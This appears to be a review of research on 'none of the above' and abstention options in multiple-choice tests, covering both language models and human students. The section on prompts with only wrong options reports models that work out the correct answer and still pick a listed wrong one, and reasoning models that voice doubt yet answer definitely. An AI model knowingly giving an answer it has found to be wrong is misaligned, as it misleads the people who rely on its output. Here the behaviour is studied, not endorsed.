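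When the models reasoned in writing, they scored 0 to 6 points higher if they saw the options first than if they answered before seeing them. The other study found a much larger gap, 30 to 40 points, between free-text and multiple-choice scores. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and benchmarks differ, but such a large gap isn't a direct measure of elimination.

Raman and colleagues also had a problem with matching. After writing a correct free-text answer, DeepSeek-R1-32B chose a wrong option only 1.9% of the time, but Qwen2.5-32B did so 67.5% of the time. The researchers therefore counted a two-stage answer as correct if either the written answer or the chosen option was right, which raises the two-stage scores and lowers the estimates of exploitation.

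The version of the study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 has the same number of models and benchmarks. It adds the finding that a model's wrong choice is often misleading about the mistake the model made. A teacher might infer from the answer "Ag" that a student had confused gold with silver, but a model could have made some other mistake and then picked whichever option seemed closest.

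### "None of the above" without the question

Raman and colleagues also applied mixed replacement to the options-only format. Reasoning models' average lead over the other models fell from 12.63 points with the original options to 5.29 points with mixed replacement.

The reasoning models' advantage may have shrunk because the correct option had contained clues that it was correct, but their frequent choice of NOTA would have reduced it anyway. They chose NOTA 55.82% of the time, compared with 30.05% for the other models, though it was correct in only 25% of items. Their chains of thought more often treated the task as a trick question and NOTA as a common answer to such questions. A model that chooses NOTA on more than half of the items can benefit from clues in the other options on fewer than half.

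If the models chose NOTA at the same rates on tests where it is always correct, the average reasoning model would score 56% without seeing the questions, and the average non-reasoning model would score 30%. This 26-point difference is about as large as o3-mini's 25-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on altered MMLU questions. Some of the apparent advantage of reasoning models on such tests could therefore come from choosing NOTA more often when unsure.

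Models may behave differently when they can see the question. Raman and colleagues tested this by having the reasoning models write an answer before showing them a list of options that included NOTA. Accuracy was 2 to 15 points lower than when the models saw the question with its original options from the start. That comparison changes both the options and when the models see them, so the drop isn't purely an effect of NOTA.

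DeepSeek-R1-70B chose NOTA on 58% of the items where NOTA was correct (recall 0.58), and 85% of its NOTA choices were right (precision 0.85). When the original answer was still on the list, it avoided NOTA 94% of the time. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model used NOTA selectively, when its reasoning didn't lead to another option, and wasn't unduly attracted to it.

This seems right for that model, and it weakens the suspicion that DeepSeek-R1-70B did well on keyed NOTA items just by choosing NOTA often. Its recall of 58% is also close to the 60% that Sánchez Salido and colleagues measured on MMLU, where the model saw the options from the start. But it chose a wrong option on 42% of the keyed items. In some of these cases it probably reached a wrong answer that happened to be listed, and in others it may have abandoned the right answer for a listed one, but precision and recall don't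 distinguish these cases.

The figures also don't quite fit the design. If NOTA were correct in 25% of the items, a recall of 0.58 and a false-choice rate of 6% would give a precision of about 0.76. A precision of 0.85 implies that NOTA was correct in about 37% of the items scored, perhaps because some benchmarks have only two or three options. The results for Phi-4-reasoning even imply that NOTA was correct in almost every item scored, so its answers may have been marked incorrectly.

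Raman and colleagues say that most reasoning models followed the same pattern as DeepSeek-R1-70B. But training in reasoning doesn't guarantee good use of NOTA. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, was right only 21% of the time when it chose NOTA. Llama 3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, was right 73% of the time when it chose NOTA, and chose it on 46% of the items where it was correct.

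### Can models reject options when asked to?

Early language models were bad at recognising wrong options. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* tested this in 2023 with two-option questions on common sense and science. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2 and Falcon to choose the right option in one task and the wrong option in another. With only two options, these tasks are logically equivalent, since rejecting one option means accepting the other.

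Every model was worse at choosing the wrong option than at choosing the right one, on every benchmark. Small models often did worse than a coin toss, even after seeing ten solved examples. On one set of science questions, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the task of choosing the right option, but its choices on the two tasks were consistent only 72% of the time. It therefore had some knowledge that it could use to select an answer but not to reject one.

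The researchers found that in many of the failed explanations, the model argued for an option it was supposed to show was wrong. On questions with more than two options, they had Llama 2 eliminate options one by one before answering, and its accuracy fell with each elimination. If a model is this poor at deliberate elimination, its ordinary multiple-choice score probably doesn't depend much on that skill. The gap narrowed in larger models and was small for some of the newer models that Cocchieri and colleagues asked to select three wrong options.

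*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* hypothesized in 2024 that a model may choose the right option without regarding the others as wrong. The researchers took questions from MMLU and from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical exam questions, and kept only those that a model answered correctly in every order of the options.

This filter removes almost every question on which the model eliminated two options and guessed between the other two, because such guesses would almost never be right in all 24 orders. On the questions that remain, the model must have worked out the answer, rejected all three distractors, or consistently preferred the key to the distractors. Either of the first two methods should give a score near 100% when NOTA replaces the key.

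The actual scores were much lower. The researchers also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. These are the results for MMLU without solved examples. The fourth column is a calculation from the third and assumes a model rejects each of three distractors independently.

| Model | Accepted the right option | Rejected a wrong option | Expected to reject all three | Chose NOTA when correct |
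|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 73% | 39% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 66% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 69% | 32% | 24% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 91% | 59% | 20% | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 42% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 44% | 8% | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70% | 53% | 14% | 17% |

Llama 3 70B accepted 58% of the wrong options as correct on questions where it had picked the right answer however the options were ordered. A model that answers by comparing options would be expected to do this, since it only needs to rank them. But Llama may also tend to agree with whatever statement it sees, and some of the "wrong" options may have been defensible.

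For every model except GPT-3.5, the last column is higher than the fourth. Poor ability to reject single options is therefore enough to explain the low NOTA scores of these six models, without assuming a bias against the phrase. After GPT-3.5 was given solved examples in which NOTA was correct, its NOTA score doubled to 49%, but it got no better at rejecting single options. Either it had been avoiding NOTA, as Llama 3 8B did before retraining, or the examples simply taught it to give that answer.

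The study's measurements of confidence are limited because they leave out the wrong options that the model rejected. For four models, the researchers compared the probability of the word "yes" for the right option with its probability for the most attractive wrong one. On average, the wrong options received between 83.6% and 99.4% as much confidence as the right ones, but the average for wrong options included only cases where the model had accepted them. The result shows that a model is about as confident when it accepts a wrong option as when it accepts a right one.

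For questions the models had got wrong, the researchers also let them select every option they considered correct. The models included the right answer in 79% to 94% of cases. This would be good evidence of partial knowledge if they had selected only two options each time, but a model that selected three of the four at random would include the right answer 75% of the time.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the wrong option that a model had chosen with meaningless text. The model then chose the right answer in 31% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. Random guessing among the three remaining options would be right 33% of the time, so some models had clearly ranked the right answer second on many questions, while others may have been guessing.

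These are old models, and later work suggests that the hypothesis fits some current ones less well. Hanna and Feng had models rate each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, and took the highest-rated option as the answer. If a model could only compare options, separating them should have lowered its accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about a point higher on MMLU this way than when they saw all the options. Qwen2.5-7B lost 7 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.

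The models sometimes gave the correct option and a wrong one the same top score. This happened on 5% of the MMLU questions for Claude, 13% for GPT-4.1 mini and 21% for Llama. Llama's median difference between the correct option and the best wrong one was zero, so on at least half of the questions it scored a wrong option at least as high as the correct one. GPT-4.1 mini separated its top option from the others much more clearly on ARC, where its highest score typically exceeded the next by 85 points.

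MMLU includes a few questions with options such as "all of the above" or "none of the above". On 78 of these, scoring the options separately lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 points compared with ordinary answering. The models could not judge "none of the above" without seeing the options above it. To choose it correctly after scoring the other options one by one, a model would also need a cutoff below which no option is good enough, whereas an ordinary question only requires finding the highest score.

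## Questions with no valid option, and "I don't know" options

A model that doesn't choose "none of the above" may still have noticed that the right answer is missing. Some researchers therefore leave the phrase out and see whether the model objects, while others offer an option such as "I don't know". These responses require different things of the model, although people often call them all abstention. Choosing "none of the above" makes a claim about the options, while choosing "I don't know" describes the model's own knowledge. If a list of wrong options includes neither, the model has to object unprompted. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, also lists refuting a question separately from declining to answer for lack of knowledge.

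The question about the symbol for gold shows the difference:

| Options | A chemist | Someone who knows no symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Ag, Fe, Cu, "none of the above" | "None of the above" | A guess |
| Ag, Fe, Cu | "None of these, it's Au" | A guess, or "I don't know" |
| Au, Ag, Fe, Cu, "I don't know" | Au | "I don't know", if wrong answers cost marks |
| Ag, Fe, Cu, "I don't know" | No listed option is true | "I don't know" |

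The last row is a problem because some benchmarks use roughly this design and count abstaining as correct. Someone who knows nothing then gets full marks, while the chemist can get them only by claiming not to know.

### Offering only wrong answers

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with two options, both wrong. The questions were simple additions (such as 59 + 63, with the options 117 and 123), 400 questions from MMLU and 200 from MedMCQA. They instructed the model to "respond solely with A or B", but counted a response as a success if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer.

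The researchers tried three versions of the prompt. One warned that the answer might not be among the options, one gave no hint, and one told the model that it must choose exactly one option. In a control test, one of the two options was right. These are some of the results for addition:

| Model | Warned | No hint | Told to choose | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
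| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 60% | 50% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 99% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, post-trained | 53% | 16% | 16% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 99% | 92% | 94.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction training | 30% | 12% | 42.5% | 86.4% |
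| DeepSeekMath-7B, plus preference training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which is called post-training. Góral and colleagues conclude that post-training can make a model less likely to question an instruction. For example, Qwen2-Math-7B's score without a hint fell from 99% to 16% after post-training.

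DeepSeekMath-7B does not fit this view neatly. Its score fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training, but rose to 100% after further training on human preferences. The researchers accept that careful preference training can restore the ability to object, so the effect seems to depend on the type of training.

The high scores of base models may also reflect poor instruction-following more than good judgment. When the researchers asked the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B to think step by step, it worked out that 59 + 63 is 122 and noted that this wasn't an option. It then invented several more sums and answered those too, apparently continuing a list of exercises. A model that ignores the instruction to "respond solely with A or B" gets credit for writing the right sum.

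Larger models generally objected more often, but not always. Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the 70B version when it had no hint, and it objected much more often when told it had to choose, which should have had the opposite effect. Its score also varied with wording, averaging 80% over six versions of the A-or-B instruction, compared with 42.5% for the original. Models objected about as rarely on the medical questions as on arithmetic, so higher stakes didn't seem to help.

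### Failing to notice or failing to object

There is good evidence that, for simple addition, some models detect that no option is correct and still choose one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected 99% of the time after a warning and almost never without one. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku kept choosing an option even when the researchers replaced the numbers with random nouns, such as "chair" and "apple". In the step-by-step test, Claude 3 Haiku correctly added 59 and 63 to get 122 and then answered "B. 123".

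In one comparison, dropping the instruction to respond only with A or B raised the rate of objections from 9% to 84%. Obeying the instruction was arguably not a mistake, since it left the model no permitted way to object.

People behave similarly. Góral and colleagues gave 50 people 30 sums, three of which had no right option, and let them type any answer. On average, they got 26.5 of the 27 ordinary sums right, but 14 of the 50 caught none of the three trick questions. These people could clearly add, although some may have been careless.

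The study's other figures for people are less reliable. It reports that participants caught an average of 2.02 trick questions. But 14 people caught none and 15 caught two, so even if the other 21 caught all three, the average would be only 1.86. The paper also concludes that over 80% of participants struggled with the trick questions. That figure seems to count everyone except the eight people who got all 30 questions right, so it includes people who caught two of the three trick questions.

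The researchers suspect that people who rate answers for post-training pass this habit on to models. They checked 50 math examples from a public dataset of human preferences and found that over 40% of the preferred answers were wrong. In one, the rater preferred 3.16 to 3 as the square root of 9. This is evidence that the data is bad, but not that it taught models to accept wrong options.

Simple compliance is a weaker explanation when the instructions allow the model to reject all the options. Kim and Jung told models to answer ABSTAIN if no option was correct. They looked only at questions a model had got right in all three runs with the correct option present, to exclude those it couldn't answer anyway. On such mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, when no option was correct, Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time, GPT-5 10.2%, Claude Sonnet 5 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano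 45.5%.

However, a model can get a multiple-choice question right three times without being able to produce the answer itself. A model that only compares the options would also pass this filter if it consistently preferred the correct one, but the comparison wouldn't reveal when that option had been removed. This may be why GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 12.8% of the mathematics questions it had reliably answered, but on 42.2% of those from a mixture of MMLU subjects. A model can calculate the answer in mathematics, while in other subjects it may depend more on recognising it. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as the number of options.

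Faulty questions don't explain much of GPT-5-mini's 42.2% rate. The MMLU questions came from the set that Góral and colleagues had used, and Kim and Jung excluded 60 of the 400 because the official answer seemed wrong or another option was defensible. The rate was 45.2% before those questions were excluded.

The wording of the instruction mattered more. On mathematics questions it had reliably answered, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time when told to abstain if no choice was correct, but 32.5% when told to abstain if unsure. The difference may arise because a model that has calculated an answer and can't find it on the list isn't necessarily unsure.

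Eltahir and colleagues found that it also matters whether "none of these" is listed as an option. When they removed the right answers to reading questions, Qwen3-32B still chose a wrong answer for 52% of those questions if "none of these" was listed, and for 99% if only the instructions allowed "none". The second version also pooled the options from several questions, so the larger number of plausible wrong answers may explain part of the increase.

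*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested more broadly whether models will object to a question. It covered 20 models and questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises and mathematics problems with essential information missing. Larger models were hardly better at objecting than smaller ones. The benchmark measures objecting, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can reject options.

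They also followed one family of models through its training. Instruction and preference training mostly made the models better at abstaining, except when a question lacked necessary context. Reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers then made them worse at this. This suggests that the problem comes from training that rewards definite answers, rather than from post-training in general.

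Training models to reason reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. This average covers two models, one of which, DeepSeek-R1-70B, did comparatively well in the experiments with a "none of the above" option. A model that is good at choosing that option may therefore still fail to object unprompted. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it.

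### Missing answers in questions about images

In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models reject a list of wrong answers, with and without a "none of the above" option, on the same 820 questions about images. They removed the right answer and either gave no hint, added the option, or told the model to answer with that phrase if every option was wrong. To score a point, a model had to answer the original question correctly and reject the altered list in every rotation of the options, so its highest possible score was roughly its ordinary accuracy.

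| Model | Ordinary accuracy | No hint | NOTA option | Instruction to use NOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM-17B | 71.5% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B almost never objected unprompted, but it often chose "none of the above" when the list included it. LLaVA-NeXT-34B did better with no hint than with the extra option, possibly because the prompt with the extra option also told it to answer with just a letter. These are old models, but their results show that a model's score on one kind of rejection can be a poor predictor of its score on the other.

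Some failures do seem to occur because the model doesn't recognise that all the other options are wrong. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose a correct "none of the above" only 3.8% of the time on a test of recognising dogs, but nearly 100% of the time when the wrong options came from unrelated subjects. Since the model could choose "none of the above" on the easier version, it probably failed on the harder one because the wrong options were plausible.

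In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried to make an older image-and-text model abstain by adjusting its internal activity. This worked better when the question didn't match the image or the options than when the right answer was merely missing from the options. They conclude that different reasons for abstaining may need different internal signals.

### When abstaining pays

Whether a model should choose "I don't know" depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer scores +1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. If p is the probability that the best-looking option is right, answering has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is above zero when

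p > c / (1 + c)

Plain accuracy corresponds to c = 0, which makes the threshold zero. An "I don't know" option is then pointless, and a model that uses it honestly will score lower than an equally knowledgeable model that guesses. The threshold is 25% with c = 1/3, the usual negative marking for four-option items, and 50% with c = 1.

The next table shows the expected score for someone who rules out some of the wrong options on a four-option item and guesses among the rest:

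| Wrong options ruled out | Chance of being right | c = 0 | c = 1/3 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| One | 33% | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| Two | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Three | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer removes the reward for partial elimination. Someone who has ruled out one wrong option should abstain, and someone who has ruled out two gains nothing on average by guessing. Eliminating all three wrong options still earns full marks, so even a harsh penalty doesn't favour people who know the answer over those who can reject the other options.

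This assumes that the answerer responds to the penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested this with penalties from 0 to 100. At a penalty of 100, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above about 99%. The models' stated confidence often helped predict whether they were right, but they mostly failed to act on it and lost many points by answering when the penalty was high.

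Kim and Jung also found that changing the penalty made little difference, but they tested a narrow range. A right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 0.5, 1 or 2, which moves the confidence threshold for answering only from 11% to 33%. A model that was 80% sure of its answer would have had no reason to change its behaviour.

### Experiments with an abstention option

An early benchmark of this kind was Abstain-QA, which Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* It has 2,900 questions, and in half of them another wrong option replaces the right answer. Every question includes the option "I Don't Know/None of the above". Because this option combines two answers, a model's choice of it could indicate either that it rejected the other options or that it was unsure.

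The researchers also tried warning models about the consequences of wrong answers. The table shows some of their results on MMLU questions. The last column is calculated from the other rates they report.

| Model and prompt | Right when answer was listed | Abstained when it was missing | Abstained when it was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.0% | 26.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, warned | 75.0% | 38.6% | 3.2% |
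| GPT-4 Turbo, warned, with chain of thought | 79.2% | 59.0% | 7.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B, warned | 26.6% | 71.4% | 57.0% |

With the warning, Mistral 7B abstained on most questions whose answer was listed, so its high abstention rate in the middle column doesn't show that it became much better at spotting missing answers. The gap between its two abstention rates rose only from 9 to 14 points, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 24 to 35 with the warning and to 51 when a chain of thought was added.

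Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with newer models in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They wrote 194 questions based on Arctic research, gave each an "I abstain from answering" option, and compared versions with and without the right answer. Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average. Abstention rates differed much more between models, ranging from 0% to 63% when the right answer was listed.

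The ranking of the models therefore depends on the penalty. The table covers only questions whose answer was listed. The shares of right and wrong answers are estimates from the rates in the paper, and the last three columns show the scores calculated from those shares using the scoring rule.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 items, c = 0 | c = 1/3 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
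| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 57.5% | 42.3% | 0.2% | 57.5 | 43.4 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.5% | 38.1% | 6.4% | 55.5 | 42.8 | 17.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.7% | 19.2% | 36.1% | 44.7 | 38.3 | 25.5 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34.1% | 2.9% | 63.0% | 34.1 | 33.1 | 31.2 |

Raising the penalty from 1/3 to 1 reverses the order. Plain accuracy would make Astra look much less knowledgeable than Sol, but part of that difference arises because Astra guesses less often.

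The small effect of removing the answer is more surprising. Sol's abstention rate rose by 2 points, but it would have risen by about 57 if none of its correct answers had been guesses and it had abstained on all those questions once the answer was removed. Astra's rate could have risen by 34 points and rose by 11. The models may have been picking the best-looking option, or they may not have treated "I abstain" as a way to reject all the options. Some of the wrong options may also have been defensible, since no expert checked the questions.

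Doctors sometimes also need to abstain because the case description is incomplete. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) included an option to seek more clinical data in 53 of its 100 questions. Five physicians averaged 66% on the whole test, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. These scores don't show how well the physicians or the models used that option.

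### What abstention rates can reveal about elimination

An abstention rate alone is very weak evidence about elimination. A model given only wrong options might abstain because it rejected them all or because it had no idea which was right. If it doesn't abstain, it may have found an option plausible, or it may simply tend to choose one. As with the two NOTA scores, comparing its abstention rates with and without the right answer helps to reveal a general bias toward or against abstaining. But even a large difference doesn't show that the model used elimination, since it could also have solved the question and found its answer missing from the list.

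Varying the penalty on ordinary questions could reveal more, because the penalty at which a test-taker starts to abstain would indicate how many options they had failed to rule out. Someone guessing evenly among four remaining options should stop answering once c exceeds 1/3. With three options left the limit is 1/2, and with two it is 1. This would only work with a model that adjusts its answers to the stated penalty, which the models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* mostly failed to do.

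## Studies of "none of the above" with human test-takers

People also tend to score lower when "none of the above" (NOTA) is the correct answer, so a drop in accuracy isn't unique to language models. Exam researchers have studied the option for decades, mostly to decide whether teachers should use it. Much of their disagreement is about whether students who correctly choose NOTA know the answer.

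### Why exam writers disagree

One reason to use NOTA is to stop students from simply picking the most plausible option. It is particularly useful for calculations, because without it a student who makes a mistake may see that the result isn't listed and know to check the work. The University of Minnesota's *How to Write Test Questions* recommends the option for calculations but not for questions that ask for the best answer. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* explains that, on a question of judgment, a student would have to compare each option with every possible answer that the writer left out.

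In 1989, Haladyna and Downing collected 43 rules for writing multiple-choice questions from 46 textbook passages, including one to avoid NOTA. Researchers had tested only about half of the rules, as Pachai notes in *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing*. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) checked a shorter list of 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. According to Pachai, 48% of the textbook authors advised against NOTA. The 2002 review concluded that experienced writers could use it with care but that novices should generally avoid it. Andrew Butler, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, is stricter and advises teachers never to offer it.

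### How much accuracy students lose

DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014) tested "none of the above" (NOTA) in *The "None of the Above" Option in Multiple-Choice Testing*. Tam and colleagues report that the average score in that study was 61.4% on ordinary questions and 41.8% when NOTA was the correct answer, a drop of about 20 percentage points, or 32% in relative terms.

Frary (1991), in *The None-of-the-Above Option*, found a much smaller effect across 20 college tests. According to Little's summary, questions with NOTA were on average only slightly harder than questions without it. These were different questions, however, so the result also depends on which ones the teachers chose to give a NOTA option.

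Pachai avoided this problem by rotating the same questions through five versions of an exam in an introductory psychology course with about 3,000 students a year. One question asked which surrogate mother infant monkeys became attached to in Harry Harlow's experiments. The correct answer was the surrogate that provided the most contact comfort. The three wrong options were the one that delivered food most often, the one present when danger appeared, and the one present longest. One group of students saw this version, another saw NOTA in place of the correct answer, and the other three each saw it in place of a different wrong option.

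Students did worse when NOTA was correct. As a wrong option, it was less effective than a good distractor, so it matters which distractor the researcher replaces. In the Harlow question, 19% of students chose the mother that delivered food and only 4% chose the one present during danger, so replacing the first would remove a much stronger distractor. *A Systematic Assessment of 'None of the Above' on Multiple Choice Tests* (Pachai, DiBattista and Kim, 2015), the published version of this work, notes that earlier studies had rarely considered such details.

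An Icelandic study found that scores barely dropped when NOTA was the correct answer. Jonsdottir, Jonmundsson and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of the number of distractors*, analysed the answers of 271 students (217 according to the paper's conclusion) in a university course on probability and statistics. On four-option questions, the students scored 87% without NOTA, 85% when it was correct and 81% when it was wrong. Adjusting for differences between students and types of question changed these figures by 1 or 2 points.

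The drop was probably so small because the course let students learn to recognise each statement as true or false, which is what they needed to do when NOTA was correct. There were only 15 question stems, and a program filled in the options from pools of true and false statements. The average student gave about 400 answers and got feedback on them.

The lower score when NOTA was wrong is harder to explain. Both scores fell, as they did for the models that Tam and colleagues tested, so a general liking or dislike for the phrase can't fully explain the results here either.

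### Should a student get credit for rejecting the options?

Gross (1994), in *Logical Versus Empirical Guidelines for Writing Test Items*, objected that a correct NOTA option "rewards examinees with serious knowledge deficiencies or misinformation". Pachai quotes this passage and Gross's conclusion that exams shouldn't use any format that makes it harder to distinguish full knowledge from misinformation.

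A student can get this undeserved credit in two ways. They might reject Ag, Fe and Cu without knowing the symbol for gold, or they might believe the symbol is "Go", see that it isn't listed, and choose NOTA.

The first case is a weaker objection to NOTA than it looks, because the same student would also get an ordinary version of the question right by elimination. The second is more serious, because a student who thinks the answer is "Go" gets full marks when NOTA is correct but would have to guess on the ordinary question, and would probably be wrong. The solver described earlier, who reached an unlisted wrong answer on 12% of items, would gain 3 points from guessing on those items in an ordinary test but 12 points if NOTA were always correct.

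There is some direct evidence that students do this. When 169 university students wrote out their work on a 30-item test of quantitative problems, those who failed to solve a problem found NOTA more attractive than the specific answers. The better their incorrect work was, the more likely they were to choose NOTA. A student who has made one small slip in a long calculation has good reason to trust the result, and so to conclude that the right answer is missing.

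If this happened often enough, NOTA questions should be worse at separating strong students from weak ones, a property called discrimination. The evidence is mixed:

- Rich and Johanson (1990), in *An Item-Level Analysis of "None-of-the-Above"*, found average discrimination of 0.584 without NOTA and 0.581 with it. Tam and colleagues cite this study as evidence that NOTA can improve discrimination, but the two figures are practically equal.
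- Frary and Pachai also found little or no difference.
- DiBattista and colleagues found that NOTA lowered discrimination, according to Little.

*Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* offers a mathematical explanation for these conflicting results. In an idealised test that mixes the two formats, ordinary questions discriminate better unless they are in the minority. This is probably because researchers usually measure discrimination by comparing success on one question with the score on the whole test, which depends mostly on the more common format. A low discrimination figure for NOTA questions might then mean only that they measure something slightly different from the rest of the test.

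Teachers can also address Gross's objection by asking students who choose NOTA for the missing answer. Pachai suggested giving a bonus for supplying it. Asking language models the same follow-up question would show whether a model that correctly rejected Ag, Fe and Cu could also give the correct answer, Au.

### The case for using it

According to Jonsdottir and colleagues, García-Pérez (1993) argued in *In defence of 'none of the above'* that questions with NOTA or "all of the above" are preferable to conventional ones for estimating ability accurately. On this view, making questions harder is acceptable if the scores become more informative.

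The eliminator described earlier shows how that could happen. As r, its chance of recognising a wrong option, rises from 0 to 1, its score rises from 25% to 100% on ordinary four-option questions, but from 0% to 100% when NOTA is correct. Luck also contributes less, because the eliminator can't get a NOTA question right by guessing.

A question where NOTA is correct can measure r much more precisely than an ordinary one. A standard measure of how much information one answer gives about r is (dP/dr)² / P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer and dP/dr is how quickly it rises with r. At r = 0.7, this is about 4.0 for an ordinary question and 9.6 for one where NOTA is correct, so one such question would give as much information as about 2.4 ordinary ones. A real exam couldn't make NOTA correct every time, but even with mixed replacement, the total score on 100 questions would be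 about as precise as the total on 114 ordinary ones.

These figures assume that test-takers choose NOTA only after rejecting all the other options. Someone who guesses NOTA when unsure may be right by luck, and someone who confidently works out a wrong answer that isn't listed can get the credit that worried Gross. The dispute is therefore partly about how students behave, which may differ between a calculation and a question about psychology. It is also partly about the purpose of the exam, since García-Pérez's argument concerns how precisely a test can place students on a scale of ability, while Gross wanted a correct answer to show that the student knew the fact being tested.

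### Effects on learning and confidence

Teachers also use multiple-choice questions for practice, because recalling an answer helps students remember it. Odegard and Koen (2007) found that NOTA can undermine this benefit when it is the correct option, but not when it is a wrong one. According to Little, students avoided the correct NOTA option, chose a wrong answer instead, and then often gave a wrong answer on a later test without options.

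Their comparison made the NOTA questions look somewhat harder than if NOTA had simply replaced the correct option, because the NOTA questions had five options and the ordinary questions had four. When NOTA was correct, students had to reject four wrong options instead of three. For an eliminator with r = 0.7, this extra option lowers the score from 34% to 24%.

Blendermann, Little and Gray (2020) found that people answered more trivia questions correctly when given no options than when "none of the above" (NOTA) was the correct answer. Little concludes that people avoided NOTA even on questions they could have answered without options. This resembles GPT-5-mini's results on medical questions.

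People sometimes work out an answer first and choose NOTA if it isn't listed. *Manipulations of choice familiarity in multiple choice testing* (2014) tested questions where NOTA was correct and only one of the wrong options was familiar. Confidence ratings suggested that people recalled the right answer and used it to reject the listed answers. These questions also helped them remember the right answer later, so a correct NOTA option doesn't always impair learning.

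Little then tested whether NOTA lowers students' confidence when it is a wrong option. Two experiments used online trivia questions with five options, and two used four-option questions in a psychology course. Each experiment had 41 to 50 participants after exclusions. The last column gives scores on a few extra questions where NOTA was correct. These questions had no ordinary version, so we can't calculate a drop for them.

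| Experiment | Ordinary | Distractor NOTA | Extra questions, NOTA correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, college students | 56% | 53% | 48% |
| Trivia, online workers | 68% | 64% | 59% |
| Psychology course, autumn 2022 | 68% | 68% | 22% |
| Psychology course, spring 2023 | 66% | 66% | 7% |

None of the differences between the first two columns was statistically significant. But an eliminator with the same average score on the ordinary trivia questions would have gained about 7 points from having one fewer distractor to reject. The participants gained nothing, perhaps because they sometimes guessed NOTA.

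Their confidence after each question didn't differ significantly between the two formats either. But when Little asked at the end of each experiment, participants rated their confidence 5 to 10 points lower for the questions with NOTA, on a scale from 10 to 50. Students' complaints that the option makes them doubt themselves therefore don't reliably reflect how they felt about each answer.

The 7% in the last row comes from a single question with very tempting wrong options. The students' average confidence on it was 31, almost the same as their 33 on the other NOTA questions, where they got 66% right. They apparently had little sense that the correct answer was missing.

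### Comparing people with language models

The 28 models that Tam and colleagues tested lost an average of 39 percentage points, about twice the 20 points that students lost in the experiment by DiBattista and colleagues. But individual models lost between 16 and 60 points, so a drop of 20 points doesn't distinguish a language model from a student.

The students and models started from different scores, so it is more useful to compare whether elimination could explain each group's drop. An eliminator who scored 61.4% on ordinary four-option questions would score between 23% and 49% when NOTA was correct (23% to 52% with five options), depending on how its knowledge was spread across the questions. The students' 41.8% is well inside this range, but the models' average was below the range calculated from their own starting score. Partial knowledge could therefore explain all of the students'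 drop but not all of the models'.

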